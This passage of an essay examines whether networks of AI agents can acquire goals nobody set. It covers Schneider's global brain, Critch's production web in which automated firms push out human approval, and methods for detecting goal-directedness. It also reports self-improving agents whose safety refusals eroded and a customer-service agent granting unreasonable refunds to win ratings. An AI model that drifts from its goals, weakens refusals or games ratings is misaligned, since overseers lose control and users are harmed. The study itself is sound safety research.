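The next premise is that people become nodes in this system. A camera that films a beach is a node that only sends information. Someone who uses social media also receives it. The service learns from what they watch and chooses what to show them next, which affects what they watch after that. Schneider calls a person in such a loop a dynamical node, or d-node. Brain implants could connect people more closely, but a phone is enough, so she thinks this premise is true too.

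Schneider's last premise is that if all of this happens, the connected people are part of a global brain. The conclusion follows, but she doesn't say that people's minds would merge or that the system would be conscious.

Nothing so far gives the system a goal. That possibility comes from her working definition, in which a global brain is a hyperintelligent artificial system that:

1. is a complex adaptive system;
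2. draws on a significant amount of the internet's content;
3. has many of the kinds of abilities that a human brain has, such as attention, prediction and memory;
4. includes nodes such as data centres, sensors and human users;
5. either sets goals and acts on them by itself, or is under the control of an organisation.

A system that meets the last condition only because an organisation controls it is "leashed in". One that sets its own goals is autonomous, and its goals may conflict with those of its owners. Mixtures are also possible, such as a mostly controlled system with some autonomous parts.

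This "either ... or" limits what the argument proves. All four premises could be true of a system that did only what Alphabet wanted. Hundreds of millions of people would then be part of a global brain whose only goals were those its owners had chosen. To show that a network can acquire its own goals, Schneider needs a separate reason to think that the owners will lose control of it.

Her reason is the megasystem control problem, which she first described with Kyle Kilian in 2023. An AI megasystem is a large system of interconnected AI services, possibly with several owners. Each company tests and corrects its own product, but products from different companies also affect one another, often while competing, and users try to subvert them. Schneider compares the companies' approach to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves. Even if a company found a problem in the megasystem, it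 would have no authority over the parts its competitors own.

The problem of authority is real, and the library network would face it as soon as two hospitals disagreed about a change. The evidence that new goals will emerge is weaker. Schneider cites an experiment in which two teams of OpenAI's agents played hide-and-seek and collected objects to gain an advantage. Their behaviour was unexpected, but it helped them with a game that people had set. The same developer trained both teams, so the experiment provides little evidence about products from rival companies that meet on the open internet.

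She also draws on the idea of dissolvence, in which parts can lose freedom when they form a larger whole. A cell in a body can't wander off as a single-celled organism can. The six hospitals that learned to agree on a format for patient records lost some freedom in this way, although none of them had wanted a uniform network.

Schneider's other problem, which she calls the network identification problem, is harder to answer. Neither users nor specialists may be able to tell where a network begins and ends. Networks can overlap, because several can use the same app for different purposes. Governments may also run what she calls shadow megasystems, which are secret systems that draw on public ones. If the library network's agents use a commercial search engine, and the search company adjusts its rankings according to what the agents open, an inspector can't easily say whether the search engine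 is part of the network.

Schneider acknowledges that it is difficult to determine whether her premise about the existence of a global brain is true, because such a brain could have hidden capacities. She thinks an incipient one may already exist "beneath our radar". If it doesn't, she expects the premise to become true within five to ten years, barring unforeseen circumstances. She finished the paper in January 2025, so that means between 2030 and 2035.

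### Critch's production web

A network might behave as if it had a goal without forming a global brain. The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a simple example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A group of friends is walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the way, and the lead may change several times before they arrive. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it tends to reach the same result whichever agent carries out each step.

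Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who helped Critch with the concept, explains that an observer learns more from the roles in such a process than from the particular agents. To understand a market, for instance, it is more useful to know whether there is a monopoly than what one firm plans to do.

Critch's main example is a story about the future, which he calls the production web. Technology companies develop software that studies a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every firm adopts it. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and energy, until they need nothing from outside the group. Their goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show a court that the firms do harm. By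 the time people agree that the firms are working against them, they depend on the firms too much to stop them.

He then retells the story with the parts rearranged. In one version, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks survive by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules relax them because their economies are falling behind. The ending stays the same, so removing one firm or machine makes little difference. No single participant has the goal of pushing people out.

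A small invented model shows how this can happen. Ten firms of equal size trade with one another. In nine of them a person approves every deal, and these firms grow by 10% a year. The tenth has dropped human approval and grows by 20%. If s is the share of the market without human approval, then each year

s/(1 − s) ← (1.2/1.1) × s/(1 − s).

The share starts at 10% and reaches half after about 25 years and 90% after about 50, even though no firm changes its policy. Suppose instead that a regulator closes the tenth firm after ten years, and one of the other nine immediately drops human approval to take its place. The share then reaches half in about year 34, so closing the firm delays that point by roughly nine years. A rule that made every firm keep human approval would stop the shift.

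Critch makes a similar recommendation. He thinks it is necessary both to try to give every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside and to reduce the competitive pressure, with more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. In the example of the friends on their way to dinner, it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it.

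Critch's story is less convincing about where the trouble starts. If every firm's software did what the shareholders wanted, it would give them the profits and warn them when food or water was running short. He doesn't describe when such software would start to fail its owners. He also says that the firms' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which suggests that part of the problem lies inside each firm.

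One reasonable reply is that owners might loosen their control on purpose. If a board that reviews every decision halves that share each year to keep up with its rivals, after ten years it will review about one decision in a thousand, even if its software has always obeyed it. Every board might dislike this and still do it. But the boards would then have a strong reason to agree on a limit, and loyal software could help them negotiate one. The production web therefore depends as much on the boards failing to agree as on competition between them.

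### When "the network wants" is more than shorthand

Critch declines to call these processes agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. His example of the friends shows why, since each of them wants dinner and the group's goal is just the goal its members share. A result can also survive the replacement of any part without being a goal, as the pressure in a bicycle tyre does when any molecule of air is swapped for another.

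The production web does correct itself, because competition shrinks any firm that slows down. But it corrects towards faster growth, and the loss of human control in the story is a side effect, like the heat from the library network's servers. If human approval prevented so many bad deals that the firms with it grew faster, the same competition would bring people back, which wouldn't be expected if the market's goal were to get rid of them.

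The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter standard in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They say an agent must represent how things are, have motives about how things should be, and be able to act on both. It must also keep its attitudes reasonably consistent, since otherwise nobody could make sense of what it does. They argue that an organised group can meet this standard, and that its attitudes can differ from those of its members.

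Suppose three hospitals in the library network must decide whether to trial a new drug. They agree that the network should run the trial only if the drug is promising, safe enough to test and affordable. Each hospital has one objection.

| | Promising? | Safe enough? | Affordable? | Run the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Hospital | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| South Hospital | Yes | No | Yes | No |
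| City Hospital | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three hospitals oppose the trial, but a majority answers yes to each of the three questions, and under the network's rule those answers mean that it should run the trial. If the network votes on the questions and follows its rule, it will run a trial that all its members think is a mistake.

A different voting system wouldn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it lets members hold any consistent set of views, counts all members equally and treats all questions alike. To be consistent, a group must therefore give up one of these conditions, and may then have to overrule most of its members on some question.

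Sceptics can fairly say that anyone who knows the hospitals' answers and the voting rule can work out the result, and List and Pettit agree that a group's attitudes depend on its members. But someone who knew only what each hospital thought of the trial would predict that it won't take place. The hospitals oppose the trial, so in this case "the network intends to run the trial" is more than shorthand for what they want.

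A single vote becomes a goal only once the network keeps acting on it, for example by finding a new clinic when the first withdraws and moving money from other projects when costs rise. If it does this while every hospital still disagrees, the whole network has a goal that none of its parts has, and people can see exactly how that came about.

By this standard, the library network is a better candidate for a group agent than the production web. It has a map of claims accepted as true, a score to be lowered, and agents that act on both. It also has a step for handling contradictions, though it sometimes handles them badly by merging them into one vague entry. A market has prices and competition but no step for comparing and repairing its beliefs. Some philosophers would object that List and Pettit's standard is too weak, and Jaeger would say that a committee or a server network has nothing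 to lose.

The hospital network has the stronger claim to a goal of its own, but it is much easier to stop. The hospitals can end its unwanted trial by meeting and changing the voting rule. The firms in Critch's story of the production web would have to reach an agreement with all their rivals, and perhaps with other countries. People who watched only for systems with goals might miss the production web.

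### What a hidden network would predict

Schneider's suggestion that a global brain may already exist unseen is difficult to test. Suppose someone gives it a 10% chance. If such a system would leave no trace, then finding no trace changes nothing and the chance is still 10%. But if it would leave a trace four times out of five, then a search that finds none lowers the chance to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2%.

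The suggestion can't be tested until its supporters say what the trace would be. Her forecast for 2030 to 2035 is also hard to test. If specialists can't tell where a network ends, they may not be able to agree in 2035 whether a particular network fits her definition.

A global brain could have predictable effects even if people couldn't observe it directly. Mayer-Kress and Barczys predicted that bursts of synchronous activity would appear on the internet as a global brain developed, because nerve cells in distant parts of an animal's brain briefly fire in step when it perceives something.

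Mayer-Kress and Barczys admitted that it wasn't clear what "synchronous activity" would mean on the internet, and much of that activity has a simpler explanation. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski noted in *Times Higher Education* that internet traffic rises when the sun comes up and falls when it sets, because people go to bed. One of the pair's own examples is the cracking of a famous code by some 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries over eight months. The coordination was impressive, but students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped organise it and everyone involved knew the aim.

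They also suggest that people inside a global brain might notice only that things went unusually well, just as a cell, if it could notice anything, might notice that blood always brings oxygen when the cell needs it. A better search engine would produce the same feeling, so the feeling on its own would not show that a global brain existed.

More modest claims about hidden systems can be easier to defend. Suppose the library network's agents neglect certain journals again, and the operators put the journals back on the list. The agents still don't read them, because they find papers through a commercial search engine that now shows those journals on the ninth page of results, since the agents didn't open them before. The search company resets its rankings, but by then the agents have learned to add search terms that exclude the journals, and within a month the rankings are back where they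 were.

An inspector who suspects that the two systems form a single loop can predict that changing both on the same day will work but changing only one will fail. If this is right, the loop extends beyond the network the hospitals thought they owned, and neither the hospitals nor the search company could have found it by inspecting only their own part.

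## How a goal that nobody set can be detected

An inspector can test for such a loop without understanding every program in it. She supposes that the network and the search engine act together to keep certain journals out of sight, works out what they would do if that were true, and checks whether they do it. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes his description of it, in which we treat something "as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern its choices.

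The main alternative is the physical stance, which predicts a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. This works better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws give its path directly, while assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a particular curve. Assuming a goal works better for a neural network that plays the board game Go. The network's mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, but an opponent can predict a good deal about its next move by assuming that it wants to win.

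Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. This test suits the search for goals that nobody set, because an observer can identify a goal before knowing who set it, if anyone did. But "helps us predict" is vague, and several groups of researchers have tried to make it precise.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between the two stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by a goal that its actions serve, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer starts with even odds. If M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, averaged over the possible goals, and M_d is the same average for the devices, then

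P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and its last move, which still allows over 100 trillion rules. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. It took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough. The odds in favour of an agent were still nearly 100,000 to one, because the blue balloon was so hard to reach that a simple rule was unlikely to get the triangle there.

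Another run shows how an observer can miss a goal. The triangle headed for one balloon, changed direction before reaching it and went to another. The calculation classed the triangle as a device until the researchers allowed for the possibility that agents occasionally change goals. The calculation then strongly favoured an agent. Any study of the library network over several years should allow for such changes too.

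The method allows only two categories, even when neither fits. It gave a 92% probability that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device, although no simple rule predicted the triangle's moves. The thermostat falls near the boundary between the categories because the rule "if it's cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally short.

The answer also depends on how much computing power the observer has. Someone with unlimited computing power could describe any agent as a device that happens to contain a planning program, and would then gain little from talking about goals. People who deal with a network of thousands of servers cannot do this, so talking about goals is more useful to them.

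### Changing what an action does

A habit and a goal can produce the same behaviour, so it helps to change what the behaviour leads to and see whether it adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose a mouse always takes the left-hand tunnel, which leads to cheese, and an experimenter moves the far ends of the tunnels so that the right-hand one leads there instead. Once the mouse has had a chance to learn about the change, it will switch tunnels if its choice depended on where the tunnel led, and keep turning left if that was only a habit.

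The operators of the library network could do the same with the neglected journals. The agents avoided these journals because contradictions raised the uncertainty score. The operators could change the scoring software so that contradictions no longer count. If the agents then return to the journals, they were avoiding them to keep the score low. If they stay away, they may only be following old routes, or they may need longer to learn.

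Kenton and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm that finds the agents in a causal diagram. Whoever draws the diagram has to mark which variables describe events, such as where the mouse goes, and which describe how the world works, such as where a tunnel leads. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that this choice is arbitrary. In their version of the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent if the diagram includes variables for how the world works and finds none if it leaves them out, though both diagrams describe the same situation. Tom Everitt, who worked on both papers, commented under a post by Kenton on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that the work's main value was to clarify concepts and that practical algorithms were almost irrelevant to it.

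### A score in bits

MacDermott and colleagues wanted a measure that allows for degrees. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement in prediction that comes from supposing that a system pursues a certain goal instead of choosing at random:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log₂ m(D) − log₂ (1/n) ) ].

D is a choice the system makes, n is the number of options it has, and m(D) is the probability a model assigns to that choice in those circumstances. The sum covers all the system's choices, E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and "max" means that the observer uses whichever model in a given set predicts best.

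The set contains a model for every possible level of success at the goal, since a system can have a goal and pursue it badly. Each model is as random as its level of success allows, so it includes no assumptions about the system beyond the goal and how well the system serves it. For a single choice, the probability of choosing option d is m(d) ∝ e^(βU(d)), where U(d) is how well d serves the goal on average. When β = 0, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes more likely.

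In the paper's main example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes one way or the other. If it goes towards the cheese with probability p on either side, the best model also predicts this with probability p, and the formula becomes

MEG = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 90%, the model's average log-probability is −0.47, compared with −1 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.53 bits. This equals the information gain from a source that is right 90% of the time, because both are one bit minus the remaining uncertainty. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for the 80% mouse and the perfect mouse are 0.19 and 0.69, which convert to 0.28 bits and 1 bit.

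| What the mouse does | How often it gets the cheese | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a side at random | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 bits |
| Usually goes towards the cheese | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| Nearly always goes towards the cheese | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 100% | 1 bit |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0% | 1 bit |

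The mouse that always goes left is predictable but scores zero, because supposing that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict it. The mouse in the last row, which avoids the cheese every time, gets the same score as one that finds it every time, because the definition measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and the two are equally unlikely. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. An observer of the library network would want that sign, because without it a network that nearly always rejected the more informative of two papers would get the same score for "learn about medicine" as one that nearly always chose it.

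Scores add up over repeated choices. Ten separate choices at 90% give 5.3 bits, meaning the goal typically makes the whole record about 40 times more likely than chance does. A system that can't affect an outcome scores zero for it, so a weather forecaster can't have the goal of making it rain, however often its forecasts are right.

If the observer has no particular goal in mind, a program can search many possible goals for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, gusts of wind, and a target area that they enlarged in steps. With one target square, a system that behaved perfectly scored 37.8 (in natural-logarithm units) for the goal they had set. With four squares it scored only 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the system is trying. The library network has the same problem, since almost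 any reading will reduce the uncertainty of a new map.

When there were four target squares, the search for an unknown goal found goals that scored 35.4 on average over several runs, nearly twice the official goal's score. The system always headed for the nearest target squares, so "reach these particular squares" predicted its behaviour better than "reach any of the four". It was still doing what the researchers had asked. A goal that fits better than the official one can therefore be a route to the official goal, so finding one doesn't show that the system has abandoned its instructions. The search also sometimes missed a better-fitting goal. With one target square, the goals it found scored 34.3 on average, while the official goal scored 37.8.

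MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, its score for that state is at least as high as its score for the outcome. Suppose the library network can affect next year's map only through the papers, links and servers it has at the end of this month. Its operators can then look for signs of a goal at the end of the month instead of waiting a year. But they can't tell from the score alone whether more servers are the network's goal or a means to a later one.

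### When a group counts as one agent

All of these tests assume a single system. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends them to groups. It treats a group as a collective agent if people can successfully predict the group's joint behaviour by supposing that it is one rational agent with one goal.

The observer needs a detailed model with all the members, a simple model in which the group is a single agent, and a way to translate between them. One function, τ, translates the detailed outcomes V into group-level outcomes V*. Another, ω, translates a change y to the members into a change to the group. The simple model is valid if, for every change that ω covers,

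P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y)).

The observer should get the same answer whether she changes the network's members and then summarises the result, or summarises the change and then applies it to the imaginary single agent.

Their first example is a common design for learning programs, the actor-critic. The critic tries to predict accurately the reward that each action will bring, and the actor tries to choose the action with the highest prediction, so neither aims at the reward itself. Suppose treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%. The critic learns these figures and the actor chooses A. If the figures swap, the critic's predictions swap too and the actor changes to B. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single agent that maximises the real reward would respond in the same way to every such change. The pair therefore clearly has a goal that neither part has,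 although engineers designed it to have that goal. The single-agent model leaves out the critic, so it can't predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic.

Members who share a goal don't always form a collective agent. Suppose two hospitals each gain 1 if both keep an old record format, 2 if both adopt a new one, and nothing if their formats differ. A single agent in charge of both would always choose the new format. Two hospitals that each respond to the other's choice can get stuck with the old one, because neither gains by switching alone. The single-agent model wrongly rules out this outcome, even though the hospitals want exactly the same thing. The model becomes correct if each hospital chooses on the assumption that the other will respond to its choice.

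Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be an agent, except in a trivial sense, if no member would change its policy (the rule that connects what it observes to what it does) whatever happened to the rest of the system. The proof assumes that the simple model keeps every detail on which the group's decision depends, and that each change in the simple model corresponds to a possible change in the detailed one. A row of thermostats with fixed settings is an example of such a group. If someone knocked out a wall, the heaters would run for longer, but each thermostat would still follow the same rule.

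The theorem can't rule out that the network from the budget example is a collective agent. Every agent's instructions stayed the same, but the network kept the agents that finished more tasks, so its selection process responded to results. The observer has to include that process among the members, and the condition then fails. This doesn't prove that the network is a collective agent.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

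To measure how far a group resembles one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, and suffer from the world's total pollution. The researchers then made some citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new votes once everyone had adjusted to everyone else.

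In the simple model, each country is one agent with the utility

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²,

where q is its own pollution, Q is the world total, and A, B and D are numbers that describe its preferences. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes in the citizens' preferences affect their country's. The researchers then used the model to predict pollution in 500 new cases, and compared its errors with those of a forecast that nothing would change.

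| Voting rule | Error if countries are agents | Error if nothing changes | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the VCG rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses whatever gives them the greatest total benefit. That total has the same mathematical form as the country's utility, so the single-agent model is exactly right by construction. The remaining error comes from the neural network's learning. The result for the median vote is more informative because nothing guaranteed that the model would fit it. Under random dictatorship, where one citizen drawn by lot decides for each country, the single-agent model did worse than the forecast of no change.

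But a forecast that ignores the tax or campaign is easy to beat. A fairer comparison would be with a neural network that predicts pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without treating countries as agents. If it did just as well, the 88.6% would be evidence that the countries are predictable, but not that they have goals. Under random dictatorship, where the method failed, the country still has a clear goal on any one day, because it does exactly what one person wants. It has no goal that lasts from one draw to the next, but an observer who knew who had won the draw could predict well what the country would do.

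Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their framework on groups of language-model agents, together with measures for single models. They cite attempts to apply such measures to language models, including one by Everitt and others in 2025. One difficulty is choosing which goal to measure. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model for the goal of producing its own text would reveal little, because any system that always responds in the same way gets the highest possible score for producing its own output.

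### Coordination without a known goal

An observer can also look for coordination first, without a guess about what it is for. Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University developed a way to do this from records alone. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests whether the state of a whole group predicts its own future better than its members do separately:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

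V is the state of the group at one step or the next, Xₖ is what member k does, and I is the information that one quantity gives about another. A positive S means that some of the information is present only in the members' combined behaviour.

Suppose two agents each choose "high" or "low" by tossing a coin, and only whether they matched carries over to the next step. Knowing one agent's choice gives no information about that, but knowing both gives 1 bit, so S = 1 − 0 = 1. Now suppose the agents always make the same choice and the group stays in the state they chose. Each agent's choice alone gives the full bit, so S = 1 − 2 = −1. The second pair is perfectly coordinated but scores negative because both agents give the same information. Riedl acknowledges this weakness and adds other tests, including one that measures how much information three agents together give about the group's next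 state.

He used these tests on a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They need to find different roles, because agents that all think alike do badly. If ten of them always name the same number, their total is a multiple of ten and can never match a target such as 47.

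Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions:

- Plain: the agents had only the rules of the game.
- Persona: each agent also had an invented identity, with a job, a personality and values.
- Persona with a further instruction: the agents also had to "think about what other agents might do".

He found signs of synergy in all three conditions. The identities led the agents to settle into more distinct roles, and the further instruction strengthened this. One agent cited its experience of rounding up cattle as a reason to start near the middle. Groups of three agents carried significant information about how far the next total would be from the target only when they had the further instruction, and most of that information came from pairs within the group.

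The groups with better coordination didn't win significantly more often. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better, which makes sense for a task where members have to work toward the same goal while doing different things. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, mostly failed to develop useful coordination.

The evidence is also stronger for the groups as a whole than for any one of them. The combined result was highly significant, but on the formula above only about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual 5% significance test, fewer than chance alone would produce. Someone who suspects the library network of having a goal would have only one network to study, so they couldn't combine results this way. Riedl's measure could still help to narrow the search, since it can be calculated from ordinary logs. Riedl set the goal of the guessing game himself,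 though, and the measure wouldn't identify a goal, because a traffic jam can also have a state that can't be seen by looking at any single driver.

### Many goals for the same behaviour

Different goals can lead to the same actions, which is a problem for every method that infers goals from behaviour. Wherever the uncertainty score is accurate, a network trying to lower the score would run the same searches as one trying to learn about medicine. Even a million records of those searches wouldn't show which goal a network has. An observer has to find or create a case where the two goals lead to different searches.

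Some goals fit any behaviour. If a system is completely indifferent to what happens, all actions serve its goal equally well, so nothing it does can count against the claim that it is pursuing that goal perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this case by requiring an agent to behave differently in at least two settings. An observer could also invent the goal of doing exactly what the network did last year, which would fit last year's behaviour perfectly but predict nothing about this year's. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's own actions out of the goal, and mention a penalty for complicated goals as another solution.

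Deciding which programs count as one system causes more trouble. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system", and Jørgensen and colleagues need to know which members belong to the group. But nobody may know this, which is Schneider's network identification problem. Just 20 programs can form over a million groups of two or more. An observer who tests them all will find some that look like agents by chance, so she should choose a few likely groups in advance and test any apparent agent again on new data.

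Finally, the most informative tests require interfering with the system. The MEG score compares what a system does with what it could have done, so the observer must be able to try other behaviours in the same surroundings. That is easy on a small grid, but on a worldwide network it could mean changing search rankings for hospitals that are treating patients, and each owner could refuse. A copy of the network would be safer to test, but it would lack the live search engine and rival companies that may be part of the loop.

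### What to change and record in the library network

The hospitals own most of the library network, so they can do better than this. If the network's operators suspect that it avoids contradictions, they could deliver papers from the neglected journals straight to the agents and, separately, stop counting contradictions in the score. Together, the two changes would distinguish four explanations.

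| Explanation | Deliver the neglected papers | Stop counting contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| It seeks to learn about medicine | It investigates the conflicts | It goes on investigating |
| It seeks a low score | It merges the conflicting results | It stops merging them |
| It seeks a map without contradictions | It merges the conflicting results | It goes on merging them |
| It follows old routes | It files the papers and returns to its routes | It keeps to its routes |

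The third explanation has a precedent, since the game-playing agent that collected keys for their own sake acquired its goal in much this way. But a merging program that always combines similar entries would produce the same results without any goal. To distinguish the two, the operators could switch off merging and see whether the network removes the contradictions another way, such as by deleting the older trial.

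Operators should choose the regions for each change at random and leave the rest unchanged, so that they don't mistake the effect of a new batch of journals for an effect of the test. Suppose they expect a network that seeks to learn to merge 30% of conflicting results by mistake, and one that seeks a low score to merge 70%. If the network they test merges seven out of ten, the odds in favour of the second explanation rise by a factor of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. Operators who began with odds of ten to one against it should now think it about three times as likely as the first. But agents copy one another, so ten merges may amount to only three or four independent pieces of evidence.

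The records matter as much as the changes. A list of the papers that agents read is not enough, because the tests also need the papers that they could have read and didn't. The operators should log:

- the options each agent had, and the gain in certainty that it expected from each
- the score before and after each action, along with librarians' own checks of a random sample of the map
- every change to the links, the scoring software and the selection of agents, and which person or program made it
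- the search results that outside companies returned, so that the operators can test whether those companies' systems belong to the loop

If the tests point to a goal, the operators can check the log of changes for evidence that someone set it. They may find that one hospital added a rule about conflicting trials, and that the merging stops when they remove it. If they find no such rule, they could start a fresh copy with the original instructions and feed it the same papers in the same order. If the copy also began to avoid contradictions, that would suggest that the goal comes from how the agents and the score interact, and the operators would then have to change the score.

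## What self-improving systems and groups of agents have done unprompted

Researchers have run smaller experiments of this kind, in which they gave AI agents initial instructions and recorded what the agents went on to do. Some agents rewrote their own code, some learned from notes on their past work, and others worked in groups of a hundred or more. They did many things that nobody had asked for. That alone doesn't show that they acquired new goals, because an unexpected action may be a new means to a goal that people supplied. A courier who cuts through a park to deliver parcels sooner still has the same goal, but he has acquired a new one if he starts visiting the park on days when he has no parcels.

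### An agent that rewrites its own code

Schmidhuber, who proposed learning progress as a reward, also imagined a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will help. Even a useful-sounding change, such as adding a new tool for testing code, may confuse an agent used to a different set-up. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a trial. The system changes its own code and then measures whether it has become better at programming.

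It starts with one agent, which consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at test problems and proposes one improvement.
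3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, up from 20% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent learned to edit a few lines of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

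Choosing the best of many agents by a noisy score slightly exaggerates the gain, but there is good evidence that most of it was real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never encountered. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, rising from 20.0% to 24.5%. When the researchers swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench problems with the evolved program and 19.0% with the original one.

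Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change. That version improved at first, but then its progress slowed, which suggests that the evolving agents were getting better at improving themselves as well as at solving problems. This is much stronger evidence of self-improvement than Buehler's loop provided.

All of these changes were new ways to reach a goal that people had set. People chose the test problems and the rule for picking parents, and the system couldn't edit either of them or retrain the language model. In Ashby's terms, the rule for picking parents belongs to a second machine that makes the first appear to organise itself. Zhang and colleagues kept the agents in isolated environments and found no sign of harmful behaviour, but they warned that if the test leaves out safety, the agents could become less safe with each generation.

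Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its whole line of descendants. Rating descendants favours changes whose benefits come later, and this longer view is what made collecting probes worthwhile in the earlier example. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has improved in several domains. It still needs some measure of improvement, and whoever supplies that measure largely determines its goal.

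### Safety lost through experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-improvement makes agents less safe. They call self-improvement "misevolution" when it goes wrong in ways the developers didn't intend. It can affect an agent's model, memory, tools or workflow (the order of steps in which it does a task).

In the clearest result, a coding agent refused fewer harmful requests when it could consult its own notes from earlier work. The agent, which used the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and summarised the strategies it had learned. Nobody retrained the model or tampered with the notes. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before the repairs and 54.4% with the notes, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

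Workflows can have the same effect. Shao and colleagues used a program that searches for better ways to organise coding work. After 20 rounds, it had settled on the harmless-looking plan of making three separate attempts and choosing the best. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

A short calculation helps to explain this. If the three attempts are independent and the choosing step always picks an answer over a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts are refusals, which happens 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time. Real attempts at the same request are probably not independent, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that favouring fuller answers can remove most refusals. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step picked more detailed answers even when they were more harmful.

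Neither result requires the agents to have had a new goal. The scores measured only how well the agents wrote code, so nothing stopped a change that raised a score from also weakening refusals.

A simulated customer-service agent came closer to acquiring a goal. It dealt with 100 customers in turn, and Shao and colleagues tested it on ten questions after every ten customers. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. The researchers found in its logs that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then come to associate refunds with high ratings. Offering refunds was a new means to good ratings. It would be a new goal if the agent kept offering them after customers stopped rewarding it, but the researchers didn't test this.

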